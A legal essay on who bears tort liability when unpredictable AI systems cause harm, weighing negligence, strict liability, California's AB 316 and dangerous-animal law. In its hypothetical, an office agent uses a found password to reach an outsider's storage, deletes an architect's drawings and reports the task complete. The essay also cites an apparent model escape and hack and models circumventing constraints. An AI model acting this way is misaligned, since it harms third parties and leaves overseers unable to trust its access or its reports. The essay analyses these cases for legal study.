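# Liability for Harms from Unpredictable AI Systems

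## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable, and what tort law asks

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges have made most of it case by case, and it applies to a new technology immediately, even if no legislature has acted. Modern AI systems complicate tort law because they can cause harm that nobody chose, in ways their makers did not program and could not have described beforehand. Someone still has to bear the loss, and lawyers disagree about whether the makers should be excused from liability because they did not expect the harm.

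The two main roles are the developer, which trains the model (the mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs), and the deployer, which puts a system to work, often by paying for access to a model another firm trained. One company can be both. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes developers running their most powerful models inside their own firms, chiefly to speed up AI research. Other organisations may come between the developer and deployer, such as a university that further trains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

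### Why developers cannot read behaviour off the design

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so anyone who wants to know why the program did something can look for the instruction responsible. Early AI worked that way too, as Rachum-Twaig explains in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020). In a modern model, engineers choose the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, but not the weights, the vast array of numbers the calculation uses. The weights start out more or less random. A training program then gives the model part of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the guess would be slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet.

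Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer, or solutions that a computer can check. Here too, the developer sets the target but doesn't specify how the model should reach it. Ramakrishnan gives a benign example: models trained on checkable problems began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering because this raised their scores. The same process can produce unwanted behavior if a shortcut earns the same reward as doing the task properly. Developers have substantial control over the result through further training and written principles of conduct, but that control is imperfect, and nobody can inspect the weights and list what the model will do.

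The same request can also produce different results on different runs. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) contrasts image generators with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. Someone using an image generator does not know which picture will come out, but does know that it will be a picture. With an agent, the user sets the goal but not the means, and the actions vary as well as the output.

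Testing is of limited help because a general-purpose model accepts any text, and no set of tests covers more than a small fraction of what users will type. The risk of a harmful command also grows with the length of a task, even if the agent is very reliable at each step. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a harmful command at each step of a 200-step task. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful command is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent.

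### Three senses of "unpredictable"

That calculation assumed somebody knew the one-in-a-thousand figure. Often nobody does, and sometimes nobody has thought of the harm at all. People call all three situations "unpredictable", though they require quite different legal treatment.

Harm is unpredictable in the instance when people know what kind of harm to expect but not when or how it will next occur. A supermarket manager knows that customers slip on wet floors, but not who will slip or on which day. Rachum-Twaig's example of a self-driving car is similar. The car runs a red light for a reason that nobody can reconstruct, but a collision at a red light is a familiar kind of harm.

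Harm is unpredictable in rate when people know what kind of harm to expect but not how often it will occur. For example, when a town opens a road junction with a layout that no other town has tried, everyone involved knows that cars collide at junctions, but they will have to watch this one to learn whether it has two collisions a year or forty.

Harm is unpredictable in kind when nobody had recognised that it could occur. For example, a family might paint a nursery with paint that passed every test of its day, and years later doctors discover that the vapour damages hearing, which no one had suspected any paint could do.

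Much of the legal dispute depends on whether a writer means that the particular outcome is unpredictable or that the type of harm is. Rachum-Twaig calls AI robots unforeseeable by definition, because a designer who could list every choice in advance would not need AI. That argument establishes that particular outcomes are unpredictable, but Rachum-Twaig accepts that courts generally ask only whether the type of harm was foreseeable. The article also makes the stronger claim that a mature learning system might cause almost any type of harm, so courts would have to either leave many victims without a remedy or call everything foreseeable, which would make the word meaningless. But this is a forecast about machines at their "technological peak", and the malfunctions that Ramakrishnan discusses six years later mostly involve familiar types of harm, such as fraud, theft and encouragement to suicide.

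### The office agent

A hypothetical case illustrates the distinctions. A bookkeeping firm deploys an office agent that runs on another company's frontier model. An employee tells the agent to archive the year's invoices by evening, but the upload fails because the firm's storage is full. The agent searches the firm's computers for a workaround and finds a password that a former contractor left in an old settings file. The contractor had also worked for an architect, and the password opens the architect's storage space. The agent deletes the drawings there, uploads the invoices in their place and reports the task complete. The architect has never dealt with either company and has no other copy of the drawings.

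In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the hacking, though the developer could arguably have foreseen it. The scenario is no longer far-fetched, since an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company's database.

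Whether the deletion was unpredictable depends on how the same facts are described. Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would use a contractor's old password to replace an architect's drawings with invoices, but many engineers would have foreseen that an agent might get round an obstacle and damage an outsider's data. Rachum-Twaig observes that choosing the level of description is partly a technical decision and partly a normative one, so a judge who chooses it has partly decided who pays. Even a developer who accepts the broader description may not know whether to expect such an episode once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million.

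### What the architect must prove in negligence

The architect would ordinarily sue for negligence, which makes people liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. In California, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill. To succeed, the architect must establish all five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damage.

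Duty is usually easy to establish. Companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone whose person or property they foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. But the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is much narrower, so it would matter whether a court treats the drawings as damaged property or the whole episode as a purely financial loss.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and it is where unpredictability causes most of the trouble. A common way of putting the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a federal appeals case of 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

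B < P × L

Suppose the drawings were worth $400,000, and the bookkeeping firm could have prevented their loss by requiring human approval for every deletion, at a cost of $20,000 a year. If the yearly chance of such a deletion was 10 percent, the expected loss was $40,000, and the firm should have required approval. If the chance was 1 percent, the expected loss was only $4,000, and the firm did not need to. The answer changes at 5 percent, where the expected loss equals the cost of approval. When harm is unpredictable only in the instance, a court may be able to estimate all these figures. When it is unpredictable in rate, the court lacks the probability, P, which decides the outcome in this example. When it is unpredictable in kind, nobody had a reason to estimate the loss or look for the precaution.

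Rachum-Twaig concludes that courts will struggle to say what level of care AI requires. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and judge human error without knowing how the brain works. A model's opacity therefore need not prevent courts from judging its developer. This argument addresses opacity well but is weaker when the rate of harm is unknown, because a new model has no accident record yet. In any case, jurors seldom have to apply an equation. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

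For the office agent, that inquiry would involve fairly ordinary facts. They include whether the developer's tests had shown the model getting around blocked tasks, whether the developer warned its customers, and whether it could monitor the agent's commands and stop them. They also include whether the bookkeeping firm gave the agent more access than invoices require or retrained it in a way that weakened its safeguards, and who left the password where the agent could find it.

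Factual cause means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The architect must show that the developer's careless testing led to the deletion of the drawings, perhaps by proving that a proper test would have exposed the behaviour and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, expects opaque models to make this very hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain type of accident, and such an accident follows, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this formulation may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, but finds milder versions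 throughout negligence law.

Scope of liability, also called proximate cause, limits the defendant's responsibility to the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. This again depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk beforehand. A claim typically fails if the court finds the injury unforeseeable. Yet van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", since courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. The last element, damage, is an actual loss, so the architect would have little to sue over if they had kept a second copy.

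### What strict liability removes

Strict liability makes defendants pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. Traditional examples include keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. The Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules, imposes strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities. Courts often follow the Restatement but are not required to.

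A strict rule would remove the element of breach, so the architect could ignore the approval procedure and the developer's test results, and the court would not need the calculation with B, P and L. The architect would still have to prove causation, scope and damage. Proving causation would no longer mean connecting a careless act to the loss, but the architect would still have to show that this agent deleted the drawings, so the activity logs would matter as much as before. Rachum-Twaig points out that even strict liability requires some foreseeability of the harm as part of causation. A defendant may therefore still have an argument if its system does something unprecedented in kind, but it loses its best argument when the system does a familiar thing at an unexpected moment.

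### "Nobody could have predicted this"

Since 1 January 2026, the effective date in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented the law as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still expressly allows defendants to offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The bookkeeping firm could not tell a California jury that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen it.

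Whether that argument should help the firm or hurt it is the central question. Weil thinks that in negligence it helps far too much: when harm comes from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", a court can point to no precaution that the defendant should have taken. Ramakrishnan thinks that it would backfire. A court can find that releasing the model at all was careless, and a developer who told a jury that it had no means of reducing the danger would be inviting punitive damages. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence against a claim over dangerously misaligned behaviour; the defendants said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This reply is strongest where the developer knew of the danger and lacked only the date or the rate, because it then chose to release the model in the face of a risk that a jury can weigh.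 It is harder to apply where all the developer knew was that its models sometimes surprise it. Whether so general an awareness counts as foresight is a large part of what separates the five main answers:

1. The law should excuse the defendant, because people can take care only against dangers that they are able to recognise.
2. The law should treat the system like a dangerous animal, so that a company that knows of a harmful tendency pays for what the tendency causes, even if it could not say when.
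3. The law should treat frontier AI as an ultrahazardous activity, one that stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care, and charge its accidents to whoever carries it on.
4. The law should keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness from plainly faulty behaviour, leaving the defendant to show that it was careful.
5. The law should extend the rules on defective products, or those that make employers answer for their workers, to the companies that supply AI systems or put them to work.

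## The case for excusing harm that nobody could foresee

The parents who painted the nursery harmed their child's hearing, yet few people would say they owe compensation, since a more careful family would have chosen the same paint. Supporters of an excuse extend this judgement to companies. They hold that people should answer for choices they could have made differently, and that an unrecognised danger gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Rachum-Twaig similarly explains the role of foreseeability in tort law by arguing that the law is meant to make people think about consequences before they act, and can reasonably require this only for consequences a human being could foresee.

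Holding a firm liable for harm it could not foresee would also prevent very little, because a firm cannot weigh precautions against a danger it has never thought of. Damages would transfer money from the firm to the victim, less legal fees, without helping anyone avoid the next unknown kind of harm. Fear of lawsuits might still lead companies to look for unknown dangers or release fewer systems, but it would burden harmless models as heavily as dangerous ones.

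### Insurance and innovation

Insurers can easily cover individually unpredictable accidents if they know how often such accidents happen. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand bookkeeping firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $400,000 loss. It can expect about ten losses a year, or $4 million, whichever firms have them, so it needs at least $4,000 from each firm. If the chance might be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the break-even premium could be anywhere from $400 to $40,000, and the insurer will charge for the worst case or refuse coverage. If nobody has thought of the harm, the insurer cannot set a premium for it at all. The architect, by contrast, knows what the drawings are worth and could insure them against loss from any cause.

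According to Ramakrishnan, the California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). It refused to hold makers of sound component parts liable for defects in the finished products that other companies built around them, partly because it doubted they could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every such product. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry may be even greater for general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to almost anything. The analogy fits well if a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model and the result misdiagnoses a patient. It fits less well if the developer's own unmodified model deletes somebody's files, because the risk then comes from the developer's product and not from what someone else did with it.

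Fear of open-ended claims may also keep useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with vaccines, and quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after legislation shielded the manufacturers. Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all received some waiver of liability. Software companies have mostly escaped tort claims too, helped by contracts in which customers accept the product as is. Ball regards software as the main source of American growth for two decades, and fears that tort liability could end its dynamism.

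Even so, Ball doubts that this protection will last and is unsure that it should last for AI, since it would leave small businesses with the loss when a system errs in a way they could not have foreseen. Ball instead proposes bargains in which developers might gain protection from lawsuits by accepting a regulator or meeting industry standards, or AI systems might negotiate a contract for each commercial use that settles who bears which risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that contracts do little for injured strangers, and that leaving the loss with the victim is as much a policy choice as moving it. The reader had careless developers in mind, but the objection also weakens the argument from fairness, because even if the developer is innocent, so is the architect, who did not release the model and earns nothing from it.

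Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law for AI. As Weil (2025) summarises his argument in *The Case for AI Liability*, social norms around AI are still forming, judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and differing state rules would burden small developers most. Frazier therefore supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil replies that uncertainty favours liability, because legislators must agree on how dangerous AI is before they write safety rules, whereas courts deal with injuries that have already happened. Weil also thinks fears for innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as both writers expect, companies will still want to invest after paying for the harm it does. The vaccine example counts against this reply, since vaccines are also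 immensely valuable but their makers collect only part of that value.

In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that liability should attach to specific applications that meet particular customers' needs, not to the base models underneath. This would exempt the office agent's developer even if it had foreseen the deletion, because the exemption depends on a company's place in the supply chain, not on what it could have known. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers completely from liability for harm through misuse or modification, though courts may need to limit the developer's duty in many such cases.

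### Oil in the harbour and a lamp in the street

Common-law courts already excuse some unforeseeable harm, and two British decisions of the early 1960s show where they draw the line. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, considered a fire in Sydney harbour. A freighter's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted about 600 feet to a wharf where men were welding. The oil foreseeably fouled the wharf slightly, but hot metal from the welding then set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf. On the evidence at trial, the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

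Under an older rule from the case *Re Polemis*, careless defendants were liable for all the direct consequences of their carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule and confined liability to damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Viscount Simonds, who gave the judgment, wrote "After the event, even a fool is wise" to warn against relying on hindsight.

Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left a manhole open in the street, protected only by a tent and paraffin lamps. After a boy explored the hole, one of the lamps fell in and broke. Paraffin from the lamp vaporised and exploded, burning him badly. The Scottish court below had rejected the claim, but the Lords allowed it. They held that a careful person would have foreseen burns from paraffin lamps within a child's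 reach, and that it did not matter that these burns came about in an extraordinary way.

The kind of harm must therefore be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. Judges sometimes find the two hard to separate. In *Doughty v Turner* (1963), a worker at an English factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of very hot liquid. Nobody had thought it dangerous to immerse such a cover, but it caused an eruption that injured a man nearby. The Court of Appeal excused the employer, although a splash from the bath was an obvious danger and one could easily call the eruption an unusual way of being splashed.

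Whether a court finds that a harm was unforeseeable depends partly on what the plaintiff had an interest in proving. The harbour fire was treated as unforeseeable in the first case, brought by the wharf's owners. But when the owners of ships damaged in the same fire sued, the Privy Council found in 1966 that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a slight risk of fire, and it held the operators liable. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue this, because if the crew should have foreseen a fire, so should the people welding above the oil.

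In the office agent case, the contractor's password and the misplaced invoices are like the vaporised paraffin in *Hughes*. They explain how the architect lost the drawings, but it is no defence that nobody could have predicted them. The relevant question is whether a reasonable developer would have recognised that an agent might get round an obstacle and destroy other people's data. This would be hard to deny in 2026. Ramakrishnan quotes a report published that May by the evaluation organisation METR, in which AI companies described models circumventing constraints and taking "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks.

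The developer would have a stronger defence if the harm had been of a kind nobody could foresee. Suppose the agent's uploads had made a new type of storage drive vibrate in a pattern that cracked the drives beside it, and no engineer had known that data could do this. Even if the developer had been careless about the agent's power to delete files, *The Wagon Mound* would give it a strong argument that it was not liable for the cracked drives. Some product-liability laws contain a similar defence for risks unknown to science.

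Neither case excuses a defendant merely because the rate of harm was unknown. The court must still address that uncertainty when it decides breach. Much of the argument about insurance and immature technology concerns the rate of harm, so it supports a broader excuse than *The Wagon Mound* provides.

### When surprise is part of the design

If AI is unforeseeable by definition, as Rachum-Twaig argues, an excuse for unforeseeable harm could cover much of the harm that AI causes. Designers can add fixed rules that override a machine's decisions, such as a rule never to kill. But Rachum-Twaig maintains that enough rules to make every action foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning, so anyone who wants these machines must accept considerable unpredictability. Rachum-Twaig's examples include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from other people's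 posts. Tay surprised the company by posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft soon shut it down.

Yet Rachum-Twaig would still hold the people behind such machines liable in some cases. The article rejects strict liability as an excessive burden, since manufacturers are not necessarily better placed than others to assess the risks of a product designed to act unpredictably. It proposes instead that courts presume negligence and hold defendants liable unless they have met certain duties, which may include monitoring the system, building in an emergency brake, and continuing to support and patch it. Defendants who met these duties would be immune from specific doctrines such as product liability, and the injured person would have to prove negligence in the usual way.

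This proposal weakens the claim that penalties for unknowable risks are futile, because none of these measures requires anyone to know what will go wrong. Someone monitoring the office agent could have stopped it when it began deleting files, even if nobody had imagined an agent using a contractor's password. The futility argument is sound for precautions against one particular harm, but much weaker for precautions that limit harm of any kind. These broader precautions help least when the damage is instantaneous or stays hidden for years, as it did with the nursery paint.

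### California's bar on blaming the machine

In 2025, California's legislators debated AB 316, a bill that dealt with a cruder excuse, that the AI system itself is responsible for the harm. Their analysts' main example was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), states that no defendant was known to have used such a defence successfully.

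The bill's effect on defendants who claimed they could not have foreseen the harm was less clear. Analysts for the Assembly's judiciary committee expected defendants to argue that an AI system had "acted unforeseeably", and wrote that the bill sought to foreclose this argument. *AB 316* (2025), the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted that remark but also stated that the bill did not change the basis of liability or make it strict. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the ability to dispute foreseeability is much of what separates negligence from strict liability. TechNet, an industry group, raised this objection in the Assembly. In the Senate, it and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

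The draft that both committees analysed did not address this problem. Legislators later added a clause, now in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, that expressly preserves evidence on all three subjects. The remaining prohibition is mainly against blaming an AI system as an independent culprit. Courts sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability because another person's deliberate act came between the carelessness and the injury, but under the section a defendant cannot make that argument about an AI system's act. The office agent's developer therefore cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent itself decided to use the password.

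In a trial, this forbidden argument may sound much like the permitted one about foreseeability, because a developer will often try to prove that a harm was unforeseeable by showing that the agent found its own way of doing the task. Judges will have to decide how far developers may use such evidence. A plaintiff could cite the analysts' remark about foreclosing the argument, but they were discussing a draft that lacked the foreseeability clause, so the remark is weak evidence of what the final law means.

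### What developers plead

Developers have so far preferred to argue that they were careful. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI. Ramakrishnan recounts that in its answer of November 2025, OpenAI claimed that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, that the model had passed, and that the company had built in guardrails. It did not plead that such behaviour was impossible to predict. Ramakrishnan found no developer pleading unpredictability, but the article's latest events date from July 2026, and defendants in newer cases may plead differently.

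The warning about punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish, is based on the Restatement, which lets juries award them for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". That could describe a developer who knew of a grave risk and released the model anyway, but not one who had no idea such a harm was possible, because people cannot be indifferent to a risk they have never recognised. However, the suits that Ramakrishnan discusses mostly concern suicide and violence by users in distress. In its answer, OpenAI described testing for mental-health risks before release, so the company could hardly have claimed to be surprised by this kind of harm.

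## The case for treating AI systems like dangerous animals

Several writers have proposed applying the law on dangerous animals to AI systems. The owner of a savage dog may know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite, or when. English judges settled in the nineteenth century that this ignorance is no defence, and American judges largely followed them. A developer is often in a similar position, because it has seen a model misbehave in tests but cannot say when the model will do so again.

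Animal liability law classifies species as wild or domestic. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous.

### Wild animals

In *May v Burdett* (1846), a woman bitten by a monkey sued its keeper without alleging that he had been careless. The court upheld her claim because it considered the wrong to be keeping an animal he knew was dangerous, however well he secured it. In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), a case about an elephant on public show, the judges went further. They held that people keep dangerous animals at their own peril, and that a species counts as dangerous unless experience has shown it to be harmless. Mulheron (2016) explains in *Liability for Animals* that the law presumed the keeper of a wild animal knew about the danger, and no evidence could rebut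 this presumption.

The keeper of a dangerous animal was liable even if that particular animal was tame. ICLR's official law report of *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957) describes a tame Burmese elephant that was passing a funfair booth on its way to perform. Somebody had brought a dog into the booth, although the circus had forbidden dogs. The dog upset the elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured a performer inside. Mr Justice Devlin held the circus liable, even though it had done little wrong and the elephant had behaved much as a startled cow might. He remarked that if someone wakes to find an escaped tiger on the bed and has a heart attack, the tiger's friendliness is irrelevant.

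American law is similar. Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to cause personal injury unless restrained. Section 510 of the older Restatement (Second) covers surprises like the dog in the booth. The keeper remains liable even if the harm would not have happened without the "unexpectable" conduct of another person, the action of another animal or a force of nature. The other person's conduct may be innocent, negligent or reckless, but the section does not mention deliberate wrongdoing.

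England replaced its common-law rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The keeper has some defences, such as that the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. By 2016, Mulheron could find no English case that had tested section 2(1), presumably because few people keep dangerous species. Litigation over animals has mostly involved dogs and horses.

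### Domestic animals

The common law applied the scienter rule (from the Latin for "knowingly") to domestic animals. A keeper was strictly liable only if the particular animal had a dangerous tendency and the keeper knew of it. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel at a London zoo crushed a visitor's hand in its teeth while he was feeding it apples. Experts testified that camels everywhere carry loads and have no natural tendency to bite people. The court classed the camel as domestic, and the visitor lost because the zoo did not know that this one was dangerous.

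Section 23 of the Restatement (Third) states the modern American version, which applies if the keeper knows or has reason to know that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies. Mulheron mentions a dog with a habit of attacking people who carried handbags. Its owner would be strictly liable for such an attack, but probably not if somebody tripped over the dog on a dark staircase, because the habit wouldn't have caused that harm.

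Lawyers sometimes say the rule gives every dog one free bite. Many American states have removed the free bite by statute. California's dog-bite law, for example, makes the owner liable even if the dog had never been vicious before. For bites, such laws hold a dog's owner liable much as the common law held a tiger's owner liable.

The free bite never fully protected owners, because victims could usually still sue for negligence. When a Great Dane that had never jumped up at anyone bumped a runner down a slope in Leeds, the English Court of Appeal found that its owner had no reason to expect this and had not been negligent. But in *Draper v Hodder* (1972), the owner of seven Jack Russell terriers was liable in negligence after they bit a small child more than a hundred times, even though the experts knew of no similar attack by the breed. He knew that the dogs roamed and scavenged as a pack,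 and a fence would have stopped them.

### The horses on the Devon road

The hardest cases concern behaviour that is normal for a species, but only in unusual conditions. Section 2(2) of the Animals Act makes the keeper of a domestic animal strictly liable if three conditions hold:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
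2. That likelihood was due to characteristics "not normally found in animals of the same species", or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The leading decision is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, three horses in a Devon field panicked at something nobody ever identified. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and galloped about a mile to a main road, where one crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate, so the negligence claim failed and the outcome depended on the second condition.

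Horses do not normally smash through fences unless they are terrified. Three of the five judges held that this brought the case within the words about "particular circumstances", so the owners had to pay. The other two would have excused the owners because the horses had done only what any horse would do after such a fright. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, recognised policy arguments for both outcomes but thought Parliament had already chosen between them. A person who chooses to keep an animal that is dangerous in some conditions arguably ought to bear the risk, but everyone might equally be expected to put up with the ordinary habits of common animals.

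The majority's reading is very generous to victims. The trial judge in the same case had pointed out that one can always find some circumstance in which an animal's behaviour is normal. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse reared for the first time and fell on his rider. His keeper was strictly liable because she knew that horses in general may rear when a rider cannot handle them. In March 2008, an MP introduced a bill to narrow the rule (Hansard, 2008), and the government consulted on changes the next year, but Mulheron reports that no reform followed.

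Victims still lose some of these cases. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse bolted while wearing an unfamiliar bitless bridle. According to the bridle's manual, fewer than 1 percent of horses react so exuberantly, and two of the three judges doubted that an "unprecedented, one-off action" could be a characteristic. Their doubts did not decide the case, because the rider had accepted the risk. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a rider whose claim failed after a fall on the gallops. The judge would find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and swerved. The cause of the panic in *Mirvahedy* was just as obscure, but the court there had clear evidence that badly frightened horses bolt over such distances.

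### New York allows negligence claims again

New York had an unusual rule that barred victims from suing the owner of a domestic animal for negligence. Under *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a victim had to prove that the owner knew or should have known of the animal's "vicious propensities". In that case, a breeding bull had attacked a carpenter in a dairy barn. Nobody had warned him that it was loose. He argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, but the court refused to infer from this that the owner knew or should have known that this bull was dangerous.

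In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals ended the ban on negligence claims. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing over a package when a 70-pound dog slipped past its owner and bit her shoulder. The owners said they had never seen it growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl, bite at the windows and slam into the glass when they came to the house, and that anyone at home would have noticed. The court also sent the strict-liability claim to trial, because growling, snapping or baring teeth may be enough to warn owners even if a dog has never bitten anyone.

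The court also allowed Flanders to sue for negligence, partly because the old rule had given owners little incentive to learn about their animals' tendencies, since an owner who was unaware of them might avoid liability. Most other states already allowed both kinds of claim.

### Which surprises the keeper must pay for

These cases treat the three kinds of unpredictability differently. If only the particular incident is unpredictable, the keeper is still liable, because liability comes from keeping an animal that the keeper knows, or is legally presumed to know, can cause such harm. The Devon horses gave no warning, and a stranger's dog provoked the elephant, but the keepers were liable in both cases.

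The rate of harm usually doesn't matter. Somebody who sues over a vicious dog need not show how often it bites, which is a considerable advantage over suing in negligence. But under *Turnbull*, very rare behaviour may not count as a characteristic at all.

If nobody had recognised the danger, liability depends on the species. The keeper of a domestic animal is liable only for negligence, while the keeper of a wild one is still strictly liable. In *Mirvahedy*, Lord Nicholls described liability for dangerous species as "independent of knowledge of the animal's dangerous characteristics".

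### Tigers, dogs and pythons

Lawyers compare AI to different kinds of animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand, and argues that companies that create powerful AI systems they do not understand should be liable on the same terms as the tiger's owner. He gives the tiger and blasting as examples of abnormally dangerous activities. However, the Restatement covers wild animals in a separate section, so a court could reject Weil's broader argument about activities and still find the animal cases useful, or accept his argument without relying on those cases.

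Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu compared robots to domesticated animals in *Robots as Animals* (2009). Nichols makes a similar case for AI in *The First Byte Rule* (2023), and considers dogs the closest match because they are also non-human intelligences that support people. Nichols argues that applying the existing rules would let businesses foresee their potential liability and give courts a body of precedent. This is an advantage over creating a new regime, but English judges have criticised section 2(2) for fifty years, so the precedents may provide limited certainty.

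*Python Hunting*, an article by Stone and Stone in volume 30 of the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* (2025), proposes sorting AI systems into "species" and treating some like dangerous animals and others like pets with one free bite. This proposal takes up only a few lines, and most of the article is about abandoned robots, which it compares to the Burmese pythons that have overrun the Florida Everglades. It recommends licences, identity tags, kill switches and bounties. Joshua Stone is, as the article discloses, general counsel of Guardrail Technologies, which sells an AI security platform and might benefit from stricter controls. The tort proposal cites Nichols and adds little argument, so it gives the analogy little independent support.

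The office agent that deleted the architect's drawings is not much like a tiger. An agent that archives invoices is unlikely to cause personal injury, so it would fall outside the American definition of a wild animal, whether or not software can count as "domesticated". The older reasoning in *Filburn*, which treats a species as dangerous until experience shows otherwise, suits AI better. A model that finished training a few months ago has hardly had time to be shown harmless, whereas the zoo in *McQuaker* could point to people's long experience of working with camels. But the same reasoning would classify every new model as dangerous, including one that only sorts photographs, and under both the Restatement and the Animals Act the classification now depends on whether the species is actually likely to do serious harm.

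The rule for domestic animals is more promising because it requires only evidence that somebody knew about a particular tendency, not a decision that AI is dangerous in general.

### Is a model a species or an individual?

The developer's knowledge may be about AI agents in general, its own family of models, one version, or the single copy working at the bookkeeping firm. These levels are easy to separate with animals, because a bite by one Labrador reveals very little about other Labradors. But copies of a model start with identical weights, so if a test shows that one copy tends to get round obstacles, every other copy has the same tendency until somebody changes that copy.

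For this reason, it makes little sense to treat each copy as a separate dog. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same office agent. If each copy had its own clean record, the developer could learn about the first deletion and still claim a free bite at each of the other 9,999 firms. It is better to treat the whole version as one dog, so that one known episode counts against every copy. A customer can still create something like a separate dog by retraining its copy, or by giving it a memory and tools that change what it does. The developer would then know about the tendencies the copy inherited, but not necessarily about those it acquired.

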